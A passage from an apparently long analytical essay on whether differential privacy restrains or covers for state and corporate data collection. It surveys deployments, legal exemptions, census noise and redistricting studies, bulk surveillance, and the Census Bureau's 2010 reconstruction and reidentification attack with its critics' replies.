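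Rogaway asked Ilya Mironov, an expert in differential privacy, for his reaction and included it in the essay. Mironov said that curator and adversary are abstract roles, which need not match business relationships in the obvious way. The definition does not specify who holds the data, so an organisation could treat its own employees as adversaries by letting analysts reach sensitive data only through an interface that adds noise. In the local model, people randomise their data before anyone collects it, so nobody has to trust a data owner.

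Rogaway accepted all this but did not think it changed much. A definition can leave open where data is stored, but a working system has to store it somewhere. Efficiency, familiarity and cost favour a central database, and so does the authorities' "fundamental desire to have and to hold the data". He predicted that a centralised design would "almost always" emerge.

### What organisations have built

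That prediction can now be checked against ten years of deployments. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) surveyed systems publicly described by companies, governments and non-profits. It counted 38 central cases and 12 local ones, so roughly a quarter were local, more than Rogaway expected. Governments fit his prediction better. Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* marks the deployments that depart from the central model, and none of them belongs to a government.

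| System | Who can see the raw data | Whose argument it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau releases | The Bureau | Rogaway's |
| LinkedIn's query system for marketers | LinkedIn | Rogaway's |
| Uber's query system for customers' location data | Uber | Mironov's on analysts, Rogaway's on ownership |
| Usage reports from Windows and Apple devices | Only the user, if ε is low | Mironov's, but less so as ε rises |
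| Google's search for new words typed on its phone keyboard | Only the user, if the step between phone and company works as designed | Mironov's |

Uber's system is the closest match to the organisation Mironov describes, which distrusts its own analysts. The noise limits what an analyst can learn from an answer, but Uber still has the location data. At LinkedIn, the adversary is a paying customer. Each query a marketer makes has an ε of only 0.15, but the monthly cap for each analyst is 34.9, and the guarantee does not restrict LinkedIn itself.

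The local systems do keep raw data from the company, but the protection is often weaker than the name suggests. Khavkin and Toch found that local systems use significantly higher values of ε than central ones, probably to make up for the local model's lower accuracy. The company sets the value, and the user has no say. Suppose a device uses its whole privacy budget to answer one yes-or-no question by randomised response. At an ε of 1.672, which Microsoft uses for Windows, the device would give a false answer about one time in six. At an ε of 8, Apple's daily value for reports on websites that crash Safari or drain the battery, it would do so about one time in 3,000. Apple's real reports are more complicated than a yes or no, but a guarantee that permits answers this accurate hardly removes the need to trust Apple.

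Some newer designs avoid the choice between adding heavy noise and collecting raw data. Ted explains that they insert a step between the users and the company, so the company sees only that step's output. Google's keyboard project collects words at a local ε of 10, and the extra step lowers ε to 0.32 for the final output. The 0.32 figure covers a single word, but each user may contribute 60 words in 60 days.

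Even a strict local guarantee requires trust in whoever controls the device. *The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2026) examines privacy technologies at Google, Apple and Amazon, and includes interviews with 8 of the 16 manufacturers that had adopted Sidewalk, Amazon's service for connecting devices to the cloud. Engineers originally intended privacy technologies to curb corporate and state power, but van Gend and colleagues conclude that the three companies gained new capabilities and more control over devices and applications by deploying them.

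Rogaway complains that descriptions of a different technique rarely mention the authority that holds everybody's secret keys. A public registry of differential privacy deployments could make such facts harder to overlook. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a prototype with 21 entries and three levels of disclosure. The second level covers whether a system is central or local, but only the third and most demanding level covers whom people must trust and why.

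Mironov's point about analysts matters more for state surveillance than his point about the local model, which does not suit street cameras. A ministry could require analysts who count crowds or traffic to use a noisy interface, but it would probably keep another way into the data for officers looking for one person.

### Cover for the collector

Rogaway extends his charge of whitewash to secure computation. He quotes a 2014 interview with Dan Kaufman, a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, about a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted. Kaufman imagined the government collecting everything in encrypted form. An analyst would get a court to approve some search terms, run the search and learn only that 12 people matched. The court and the agency would then each use a key to reveal the 12 names.

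Rogaway dismisses this as "utter nonsense", partly because it is unclear who would hold which key and which data. That objection is weaker against the intersection warrants that Segal and colleagues proposed in the same year, which do specify this. His other complaint, which applies to both proposals, is that Kaufman assumed the government had to collect everything, and the encryption made this sound acceptable.

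Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, develop this charge against differential privacy in more detail. They call differential privacy a major advance and say the problems they describe do not follow automatically from using it. They worry about the gap between what the theorem guarantees and how organisations invoke it. They imagine a hospital that studies patients with a rare genetic disease and promises not to reveal who has it. An insurer combines the published results with consumer spending data, identifies people likely to have the disease and raises their premiums. When the patients protest, the company that ran the privacy system replies that it worked as intended, because the insurer could have drawn similar conclusions without the published statistics.

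In such a case, several assumptions behind the theorem can fail without anyone breaking the stated guarantee. The hospital may have published earlier papers on the same patients without adding noise, or it may have had no good reason to gather the data. The people who choose ε may work for the same organisation as those who want accurate results, and they can withhold their reasons by calling them trade secrets.

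Seeman and Susser also see a bias in how organisations choose ε. A curator can calculate how accurate the results will be at each value, but the danger to patients is harder to judge because it depends on facts that ε leaves out, such as how unusual a patient's record is. The need for accuracy therefore sets a minimum for ε, while nothing as definite sets a maximum. If the results are too noisy, the obvious remedy is to raise ε, which weakens privacy. Publishing the algorithm and its ε can even help the curator afterwards, because the curator can say it disclosed the risk. The local model does not fix this, because the same organisation usually still chooses the questions, the method and ε.

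*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that engineers who train machine-learning models now have enough guidance to choose ε sensibly. It adds that treating the choice as a flaw can hurt users, by putting organisations off differential privacy or steering them towards dubious trust arrangements. This answers the worry that nobody knows how to choose ε, but not the worry that the curator chooses it alone and in its own interest. Khavkin and Toch found no stated reason for the parameters in 8 of the 32 commercial deployments they surveyed and 2 of the 10 by governments or non-profits. Seeman and Susser want the people whom the data describes to help set an upper limit on ε.

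The charge fits a government better when the guarantee helps it collect data it would not otherwise have collected. The US Constitution requires a census, so the Census Bureau would have gathered the same answers in 2020 without differential privacy, which affected only what the Bureau published. But a city council that doubts whether to install a new camera network may agree once it hears that the system will carry a mathematical guarantee, even if the guarantee covers only the visitor counts.

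### Exemptions in data protection law

In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) describe a legal version of the problem. Data protection laws mostly impose duties on those who collect, hold or process personal data, meaning data that identifies or could identify someone. These duties shrink or disappear when data is anonymous, so an organisation that wants more data has a reason to choose techniques that let it say it never held personal data. Yew and colleagues assume the techniques work as promised and blame the law for the result.

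Yew and colleagues' main case is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard sold Google customer data so that Google could learn how its advertisements affected shopping in person. A Google spokesperson said that encryption prevented both sides from viewing information that identified the other's users. The researchers class the method as secure computation and argue that it removed security and commercial worries that might once have kept the two sets of records apart. Google could then connect the advertisements people saw with what they bought in a shop, when they bought it and how much they paid.

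Two further cases concern who is responsible for personal data. In federated learning, phones train a shared model on their own data and send the company only updates to the model. European law places duties on the "controller" and the "processor" of personal data, and Yew and colleagues warn that phone owners might count as controllers of their own data, which would blur the company's responsibility towards them. Similarly, a cloud company that computes on encrypted data can say that it never handled anything personal. Yew and colleagues compare this with complaints in the EU that Microsoft calls itself a mere processor of pupils' data and treats school districts as the controllers, which leaves the schools with auditing duties they often can't carry out.

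In the Google case, two companies actually linked their records. The arguments about federated learning and encrypted computation are about what the law might allow, and Yew and colleagues cite no court that has accepted such a defence.

Promoters of these techniques describe the same effect but approve of it. *Technical Case Study of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) for Public Health* (2026) reports that more than 71% of countries now have data protection rules. It presents the techniques as a way to keep combining phone records with other data, a practice that has helped manage dengue in Pakistan. Both sides therefore agree that the techniques make it possible to join data that the law might otherwise keep apart. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose, which a guarantee about the computation does not restrict.

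The research institute Data & Society (2025) extends the argument to the workplace, where an employer could analyse staff and predict their behaviour without "touching" personal data, and so tighten its control over them while obeying privacy law. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, attribute the problem to a habit of treating privacy as only confidentiality. One of their examples is NeuralHash, Apple's 2021 proposal to check photographs on people's phones against a list of known child abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing about photographs that did not match, but the software would work equally well with a list of protest posters.

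These cases come from business and apply only partly to governments. The EU's main data protection law does not cover national security or police investigations, so a spy agency has little need for an exemption for anonymous data. A welfare office or a transport department might well use one. Yew and colleagues suggest a test borrowed from patent law, where a product that does the same thing in the same way, with the same result, can infringe a patent even if it falls outside the patent's literal wording. A regulator could likewise judge a system by what it does to people, whatever form its data takes. Yew and colleagues also approve of some uses, such as a Boston wage-gap study in which employers contributed their data for a computation announced in advance.

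### Harm to members of a group

Suppose a ministry films the entrance to a mosque and gives the police a weekly count of visitors, at ε = 0.1 for each person's visits that week. It counts each person once, which keeps the sensitivity at 1. If 4,000 people come, the noisy count will usually be within 30 of the truth. The police then set up a checkpoint in the street and stop everyone who approaches, including people the camera has never recorded. The privacy guarantee has been fully met, and the checkpoint would still be there if any one worshipper's record had been deleted.

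A smaller ε would not solve this. Privacy losses add up across people, as they do across one commuter's appearances on camera, so 4,000 people at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 400, which gives no protection. To hide the whole congregation's presence at ε = 1, the ministry would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 5,700, which is more than the number of visitors. Any count accurate enough to be useful will reveal the group's presence.

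People may also stay away because they know about the camera, whatever the ministry does with the footage. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* uses "legibility" to mean what a state can reliably observe and act upon. Differential privacy in the central model doesn't change legibility, because the state still has the recordings.

Classification can also harm people individually. Seeman and Susser mention that American Express cut a customer's credit limit because his shopping resembled that of people who paid late. In an example from Yew and colleagues, a language model could infer that a writer probably lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn". The model could make this inference only because it had learned how other people write.

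Defenders say this is a different problem from the one they set out to solve. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), ten specialists answered a working paper that had questioned the privacy protection in the 2020 census. Its predictions of race or ethnicity for about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, based on their names and addresses, appeared to be as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data. Bun and colleagues replied that this was the intended result. They argued that the prediction changes if a voter moves across the country, so it rests on a pattern in the population and doesn't expose anyone's census form.

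Seeman and Susser call this defence reasonable. But Dwork and Roth grant that such patterns can still harm people, and preventing that harm requires rules about use. Yew and colleagues would let organisations benefit from the exemption for anonymous data only if they accepted duties towards everyone affected by their systems, including people outside the dataset. Such a rule might forbid the police from using predicted religion to choose whom to stop, and it would apply at any value of ε.

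The two sides disagree more about whether a government that can advertise a formal guarantee becomes less likely to adopt such rules. Neither Seeman and Susser nor Yew and colleagues report a case where this happened, so the charge that these guarantees give governments cover remains a plausible suspicion.

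## The view that noise costs more than it protects

Other critics object to formal privacy guarantees because noise distorts the data. Demographers and voting-rights researchers fear that it spoils figures the public relies on. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, need exact records of particular people, which the noise is meant to hide.

### Small groups and large ones

At ε = 0.1, a count has a typical error of about 14, whatever the size of the group. That error is negligible for a city of 300,000, but for a block of 30 people it is nearly half the population, and about one time in 40 the noise would push the published count below zero.

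Raising ε to 1 would reduce the error to 1.4, but agencies rarely publish only one number about a block. An agency that splits a budget of 1 among ten tables about the same residents would again have errors of about 14 or more.

In the local model, the error is larger and grows with the size of the group. At ε = 0.1, a person answering a yes-or-no question by randomised response tells the truth only 52.5% of the time, so people with the trait are only five percentage points more likely to say yes than people without it. To estimate how many have the trait, a statistician must multiply the surplus of yeses by 20, which also multiplies the random variation. Each answer then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 10. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error for n answers has a standard deviation of about 10 × √n.

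| Size of group | Typical error, central model | Typical error, local model |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 14 (0.005% of the group) | 5,500 (1.8%) |
| 4,000 | 14 (0.4%) | 630 (16%) |
| 30 | 14 (47%) | 55 (183%) |

At this ε, keeping the error to 1% of the group requires about 1,400 people in the central model and a million in the local model.

### "Fool's Gold"

In *Fool's Gold* (2014), Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy warned lawyers and policymakers that adopting differential privacy as the gold standard would be "a disastrous mistake". They accepted that it suits a narrow set of research uses. For most analyses, they argued, it gives either useless protection or very wrong results, such as average incomes in the negative millions and correlations well above 1. Sarathy and Muralidhar had already examined the problem in *Evaluating Laplace Noise Addition to Satisfy Differential Privacy for Numeric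 Data* (2011), after noticing that most published illustrations used counts.

Noise can make a published average negative. Suppose a town of 10,000 people publishes its average income at ε = 0.1, and the curator wants to protect anyone who might live there, including someone who earns $1 billion a year. Changing one person's income could move the average by $100,000, so the noise needs a scale of $1 million. If the true average is $50,000, the published figure will be negative almost half the time and below minus $1 million about one time in six.

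The engineer Anand Sarwate replied in a blog post, *An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), that the article criticizes one algorithm as if it were the definition of differential privacy. Adding Laplace noise to the finished answer is only the simplest way to meet that definition. In the town, the curator could count every income above $500,000 as $500,000. One person could then move the average by at most $50, and the typical error would fall to about $700. Sarwate also pointed out that anyone who knows the distribution of the noise can calculate how far off an answer is likely to be. But he agreed that differential privacy is probably not the best solution for every data-sharing problem.

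Sarwate seems right about the absurd averages. With the cap, though, the published average no longer reflects how rich the town's richest residents are. Better algorithms can avoid losing accuracy unnecessarily, but they can't both reveal an unusual person and hide her.

A commenter on the post, who claimed to do medical research, saw little point in protecting the last of 100 million hospital visit records from an attacker who already has the other 99,999,999. A method that didn't guard against such extreme cases could sometimes add less noise. Statistical agencies have traditionally taken a similar approach. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* describes their practice since the 1970s as "utility-first", meaning that they choose methods that keep the data useful and set the amount of protection by rule of thumb.

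### Electoral maps and the 2020 census

In the three censuses before 2020, the Census Bureau relied on record swapping, which exchanged some households with similar ones in other blocks. Each swapped pair had the same number of adults and children, so each block's total population stayed exact.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with an algorithm named TopDown, which adds noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. A second step, post-processing, adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative, small areas add up to larger ones, and each state's total matches the confidential figure. The demographer Steven Ruggles and colleagues objected to the plan in 2019. According to Bowen and Garfinkel, critics complain that so much noise makes statistics unusable for any practical purpose.

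Drawing electoral districts is a demanding test of noisy census data because American law requires districts of nearly equal population. The Bureau ran TopDown on the 2010 census so that outsiders could compare the results with the figures it had already published. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison for a version with ε = 12.2. The researchers used the noisy data to generate 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts by computer, allowing no district to differ from the average population by more than 0.1%. In 9,915 of the maps, at least one district exceeded that limit according to the published 2010 figures.

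Kenny and colleagues also found that the errors tended to lower the counts for racially mixed precincts and raise them for precincts where most people were of one race. These errors may not cancel out when similar precincts are close together. Across 70 congressional districts, the noise changed the population count by an average of 308 people, but by 2,151 in two districts in and around Philadelphia. They suspected that the pattern came from post-processing, which prioritized accuracy for the largest racial group in each area.

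The Bureau had asked for comments on this version. According to Harvard Magazine's *Racial Bias and Redistricting* (2022), it announced changes a few weeks after receiving the team's findings. It altered the post-processing and raised ε to 19.61, a controversial choice. When Kenny and colleagues repeated their tests, the largest error in any congressional district they examined had fallen from 2,164 people to 319. About half of the bias against mixed precincts remained, because the Bureau had not tried to minimise errors for precincts.

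The improvement also weakened the privacy guarantee. Raising ε from 12.2 to 19.61 multiplies the permitted probability ratio by about 1,600. Under the general bound, someone who thought a fact about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could now become more than 99% sure of it. That is an upper limit for all the tables together, and the real exposure may be far lower. Still, the weaker guarantee gives some support to the complaint in *Fool's Gold* that organisations must choose between bad data and weak guarantees.

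Other researchers were less worried about the maps. In *Census TopDown* (2022), Cohen, Duchin and colleagues ran an early version of the algorithm on reconstructed records for Texas, because the real records stay confidential for 72 years. At ε = 1 below the national level, compact districts of about 13,000 people in Dallas County had errors in the low hundreds. Errors in neighbouring blocks partly cancelled, especially where a district kept larger census areas whole.

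They also tested how noise affects a method that experts use in court to show that racial groups vote differently. The method fits a line to results from many precincts. The noise at first seemed to weaken the evidence, but this effect almost disappeared when they left out tiny precincts or gave more weight to precincts with more votes.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) then tested the final version on 93 state legislative maps across the country. Courts usually accept such a map if no district's population differs from the average by more than about 5%. In half of the 93 cases, at least 40% of the computer-drawn maps that met this limit on the noisy data exceeded it on the 2010 figures.

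A small safety margin is enough to prevent violations in most cases. When Cianfarani and Cohen drew the maps to a limit of 4.5%, violations disappeared in more than half of the cases, and at 4% they disappeared in 90%. A small margin works because the mapmaker's own choices account for nearly all the deviation. In the Louisiana senate, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.08% of a district's population.

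Results for districts with a Black majority were more sensitive to the choice of dataset. Cianfarani and Cohen used a computer to search for Georgia house maps with as many such districts as possible, as plaintiffs in voting-rights cases do. In 66% of these maps, the number differed between the two datasets, and the noisy data usually showed too many. Part of the difference comes from the older swapping, which also altered racial counts. A safety margin should also help here. The largest error they saw in a Georgia district's Black majority was 196 people, while the smallest majority in the plaintiffs' maps in *Allen v. Milligan*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, was 256.

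No margin for noise is workable for congressional districts, because more than half the states balance them to within a single person. Cohen and colleagues think the census was never accurate enough to justify that practice. Kenny and colleagues take the law to require districts to be equal by the confidential count, which mapmakers can't see. Cianfarani and Cohen instead think the published figures should remain the only benchmark, in which case noise cannot make a map illegal. No court has decided the question.

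### Errors the census already had

The noise is most fairly compared with the other errors in a census. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 census missed 3.3% of Black residents and 5% of Hispanic residents, and overcounted White residents by 0.7%. In real districts of 64,000 to 128,000 people, the noise changed the total by less than 0.15% nine times out of ten. Populations also shift between censuses. After the 2000 census, states drew congressional districts with an average deviation of 613 people. By 2010, that deviation had grown to about 138,000, or 19% of a district.

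The comparison looks different for blocks. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, measured the errors without seeing the confidential records. They used the noisy counts from before post-processing, which are right on average. Subtracting these from the final counts cancels the unknown true values, and averaging the differences over many areas leaves any systematic error.

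They estimate that TopDown adds an average error of 4.9 people to a block's population, when the median inhabited block has only 23. Omissions and wrongful inclusions already caused an average error of 5.5, and mistakes such as placing a home in the wrong block added 1.5. Without post-processing, the noise alone would have caused an average error of 39.

Ordinary census errors grow with a block's population, averaging 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents and 14.5 in blocks with more than a thousand. The noise added for privacy stays about the same, so it matters little in a large block but may be by far the largest source of error in a tiny one.

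Kenny and colleagues found that swapping, the Bureau's earlier method, had distorted counts of racial groups about as much as TopDown does. Users could not tell, because the Bureau has apparently never published error figures for swapping. With differential privacy, an agency can publish the amount of noise without weakening the guarantee. The Bureau was slow to take advantage of this, as *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (McCartan, Simko and Imai, 2023) describes. It released the noisy counts only in 2023, after an open letter, a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. Researchers can now correct for the noise in ways that swapping did not allow.

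The case against the noise is therefore weak for electoral districts but much stronger for single blocks and small minorities. How much privacy the noise added is also disputed. Ruggles and David Van Riper, for instance, think chance explains much of the Bureau's evidence that the old tables exposed people. The June 2026 order against noise, as quoted in Brookings' *What's the noise?*, makes a broader appeal to "accurate and objective information".

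### Exact records of particular people

Security agencies often care most about small numbers. Suppose the police want to know whether two people or ten are staying at a farmhouse, and think both equally likely. With a noisy count at ε = 0.1, they would be right only about two times in three. The same noise would barely affect their estimate of a rally of 20,000.

*Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence*, a 2015 National Academies study, is the best-known official statement of the agencies' case. President Obama had asked whether software could let agencies collect information only on chosen targets instead of in bulk. The committee concluded that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection when analysts need to look into the past of a newly discovered target. If a man becomes a suspect today, analysts may want to know whom he phoned last year, and they can learn that only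 from a record made at the time. He was not yet a suspect then, so an archive that blurred the records of people who were not suspects would have blurred his too.

That conclusion concerns what software can do, and the committee did not judge whether the ability to search the past was worth the loss of privacy. It also thought automatic controls could help restrain how analysts use the archive, for example by limiting which searches they can run and keeping a log for auditors. Such controls leave the records exact and restrict access to them, much as the split keys of Segal and colleagues do.

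Later official reviews have reached different conclusions about the value of these records. In Britain, David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four bulk powers in 2016. He found a proven operational case for three of them, including bulk interception, and judged that alternatives were often slower, less effective or more intrusive. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 on the programme that had replaced the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The replacement programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. An agency's need for exact records in principle is therefore weak evidence of how much a particular programme achieves.

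Some people who work with the US government see a place for differential privacy in security work, but not in the search for suspects. Khanna, McCormick and colleagues (2024), a team that includes data scientists and privacy lawyers at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, report in *Position* that federal security officers avoid differential privacy mainly because no government authority has approved it for sensitive tasks. They suggest that agencies could use it to let staff with lower clearances handle statistics drawn from Top Secret data without being able to work back to individual records. This would protect secrets from some of the agency's own employees, but those with full clearance would still see everything.

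### Whether the lost accuracy is a defect

Noise most distorts statistics about individuals and small groups, the people a surveillance agency most wants to single out. Someone who wants to restrain the state could say that this is the purpose of the guarantee, so the system is working as intended if officers can't use it to find out who was at the farmhouse.

But small groups also need accurate statistics for their own protection. Suppose 30 Roma people live in a town and the police stopped 12 of them last year. At ε = 0.1, an auditor could not reliably distinguish 12 from zero. A small tribe seeking funds, or a minority trying to show that an electoral map dilutes its votes, faces the same difficulty. Khanna and colleagues, who favour wider use of differential privacy, acknowledge that its noise disproportionately affects underrepresented communities.

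If the police hold the raw records and publish only noisy totals, the auditor loses the evidence of discrimination while the police can still look up all 12 people by name.

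## Whether published statistics expose individuals

Adding noise makes statistics less accurate, which is justified only if exact statistics would expose people. Specialists largely agree that this can happen in principle but disagree about how often it happens with real tables. Most of the argument concerns an attack that the Census Bureau carried out on its own 2010 figures.

### Too many answers, too accurate

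In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that answering too many questions too accurately reveals a database's contents. In their model, each person has one secret, recorded as 0 or 1, such as whether the police have ever arrested them. An analyst can choose any group of people and ask how many have a 1. The curator may distort each answer by at most a fixed amount B.

Suppose the curator answers this question for every possible group. The analyst then looks for any list of 0s and 1s whose counts are all within B of the curator's answers. The people who have a 1 on this list but a 0 in reality form one such group. Its true count is zero, so the curator's answer for it was at most B, and the list's count for it is at most 2B. The group therefore has at most 2B members. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 2B people, so the list is wrong about at most 4B people. With 1,000 people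 and answers that are off by up to 10, the analyst gets at least 960 secrets right.

There are far too many possible groups for any curator to answer queries about all of them. Dinur and Nissim also showed that a much smaller number of randomly chosen groups is enough to reconstruct most of the data if the errors stay well below the square root of the number of people (1,000 for a population of a million). Differential privacy prevents this reconstruction because a fixed privacy budget requires more noise in each answer as the number of answers grows.

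*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes the theorem as the "death knell" for the methods that statistical agencies typically used. But agencies publish fixed tables and do not answer questions about random groups. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published figures, in which case nobody can tell which is real. Fewer databases fit when an agency publishes more figures about fewer people.

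### Seven residents

Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, invented a block with seven residents to show how little is needed. Their imaginary agency records each person's age, sex, race and marital status, and withholds every figure based on only one or two people. It publishes the following:

| Group | Number | Median age | Mean age |
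|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

Multiplying a group's mean age by its size gives the sum of its members' ages. From there, a reader can identify everyone with pencil and paper:

1. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194, and those of the three who are female add up to 110. The fourth is therefore a man aged 84.
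2. The three males' ages add up to 132 and their median is 30. One is 84, so the others are 30 and 18, and both are White.
3. The White residents' ages add up to 72. The two men account for 48, so the third is a woman of 24.
4. The three Black females have a median age of 36, so the other two ages add up to 74. The median for all four Black residents is 51, which is halfway between 36 and 66. One of the two is therefore 66 and the other is 8.
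5. The married adults' ages add up to 216. Only the residents aged 30, 36, 66 and 84 make that total, so the other three are single.

The agency withheld the figures for Black men because there was only one, but the remaining figures still reveal him. If the agency also withheld the rows for females and males, eight sets of residents would fit the figures, but the same four Black residents would appear in all eight. Solving larger blocks requires a computer, but ordinary software is enough. One free program solved this example in under a tenth of a second on a 2013 laptop.

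### The attack on the 2010 census

To protect the 2010 census, the Bureau selected households that were easy to recognise for record swapping, then made its tables from the swapped file. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, explain that the Bureau kept the details secret because they might help someone undo the protection. About 96% of the swapped file matches the real answers, but only 74% does in blocks with fewer than ten people.

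The Bureau treated even the swapped file as confidential. It released individual records only as a 10% sample and for areas of at least 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for single blocks from the same file with no further protection, because it assumed that combining people into totals hides individuals.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption for the Bureau in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. (The preprint was first titled *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, and the Harvard Data Science Review published the final version in 2025.) They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, or about 5 billion of the more than 150 billion published figures. They treated each figure as an equation and used software to find, for every block, a list of residents that satisfied all the equations. Each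 record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

The block tables give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, so the main uncertainty is which race and ethnicity belong to which person. For every block, the researchers calculated how much two lists of residents that fit the tables could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fits, which an outsider can confirm from the published tables alone. With two fewer tables, the attack would have determined the records of 14.3 million fewer people.

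Only one set of 16 residents fits the tables for one block in Jefferson County, Alabama. Twelve are Black and four are White, and the only man aged 67 to 69 is White. Anyone who knows which neighbour is the man of that age can learn his race and ethnicity from the reconstruction.

Nationally, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a real census answer when the researchers compared ages by band. When they required the exact age, the share fell to 46.6%, because most block tables give only age bands for adults.

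To attach a name to a reconstructed record, an attacker needs a second file that lists people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker finds the person in that file who has the same block, sex and age as the reconstructed record, then adds the record's race and ethnicity to that person's entry. Abowd and colleagues tried this with two such files and checked the results against the confidential answers.

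The first file combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Its quality was poor, and only 37% of the usable records agreed with the census on where a person lived, their sex and their age band. The attack linked 166 million of its records to reconstructed ones, and 68 million of these links, or 41%, were correct in every respect. The second file represented the worst case, an attacker whose information on addresses, sexes and ages was as good as the Bureau's own. With that file, the attack made 268 million links, and 209 million of them, or 78%, were correct.

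### Comparison with guessing

The Bureau presented these national figures as alarming. In 2021, John Abowd, then its chief scientist, told a court about an earlier version of the attack, which had produced some 179 million correct links. According to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), he called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Critics replied that the Bureau had never checked how well an attacker could do by guessing.

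Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, made that comparison for the reconstruction step. They filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew more random combinations and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8% of cases, so about 40.9% of random records should match somebody on all four characteristics. The Bureau's figure at the time was not much better, at 46.48%.

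Abowd and colleagues object that this comparison lets many random records match the same real person, whereas their method uses each person only once. The comparison also requires exact ages, where the reconstruction is weakest. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction got all four characteristics right just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper answer that guessing a person's exact age within a five-year band would succeed about 20% of the time. That seems right, but in saying so they concede that the tables had already revealed the band and the rest of the record.

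Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, put the objection more simply. Using only people's addresses, he guessed that everyone belongs to the most common race and ethnicity on their block. His guesses covered 98% of people and were right 75% of the time. The Bureau's attack was right equally often but covered 85% of people and also required each person's age and sex. Francis's method worked equally well on the 2010 data after the Bureau had added noise to it. He concluded that the Bureau was measuring privacy badly, since it openly intends its tables to support this kind of inference.

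The final version of the Bureau's study includes such guesses. The table below gives the share of links that were right in the worst case, first for everyone and then for a group of people who are easy to single out. People in this group live in blocks where only one list fits the tables, nobody else on their block has the same sex and age band, and their race or ethnicity differs from the most common combination there.

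| Method | Everyone | People who stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing at random in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The first column supports the critics. Across the whole population, the attack barely beat the simplest guess, and with the commercial file it did worse than that guess, at 41% against 46%. The large national totals are therefore poor evidence that the tables exposed anyone.

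The second column is much harder to dismiss. Guessing from the neighbours fails for someone who differs from them, so an attacker who is right about such people 95% of the time must be using their own census answers. If the only Asian man in his thirties on a block had not returned his form, an attacker could not have inferred his race from the tables. Differential privacy is based on this comparison between the results with and without one person's data.

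The study's abstract says an attacker can infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people, but that is the size of the whole group. The attack linked 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million, less than 1% of the population. It missed the others largely because the swapped file had no matching person on their block, so swapping gave some protection. The researchers also used the confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours. An outsider would have to judge this from the reconstruction, where swapping has put some households on the wrong block, so an outsider's success rate could be lower than 95%.

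But the problem extends beyond this group. Some 23.8 million people live on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and are not of their block's most common race and ethnicity. Even with the poor commercial file, the attack was right about more than half of those it linked, and it beat the proportional guess by at least 32 percentage points.

The researchers ran the same attack on the 2010 data after protecting it with the noise system built for the 2020 census. For the people who stand out, the success rate fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion. Francis's guess still works on the noisy data, as he says, because the noise hides residents who differ from the general pattern of their block but leaves the pattern itself visible.

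### Whether an attacker could trust the result

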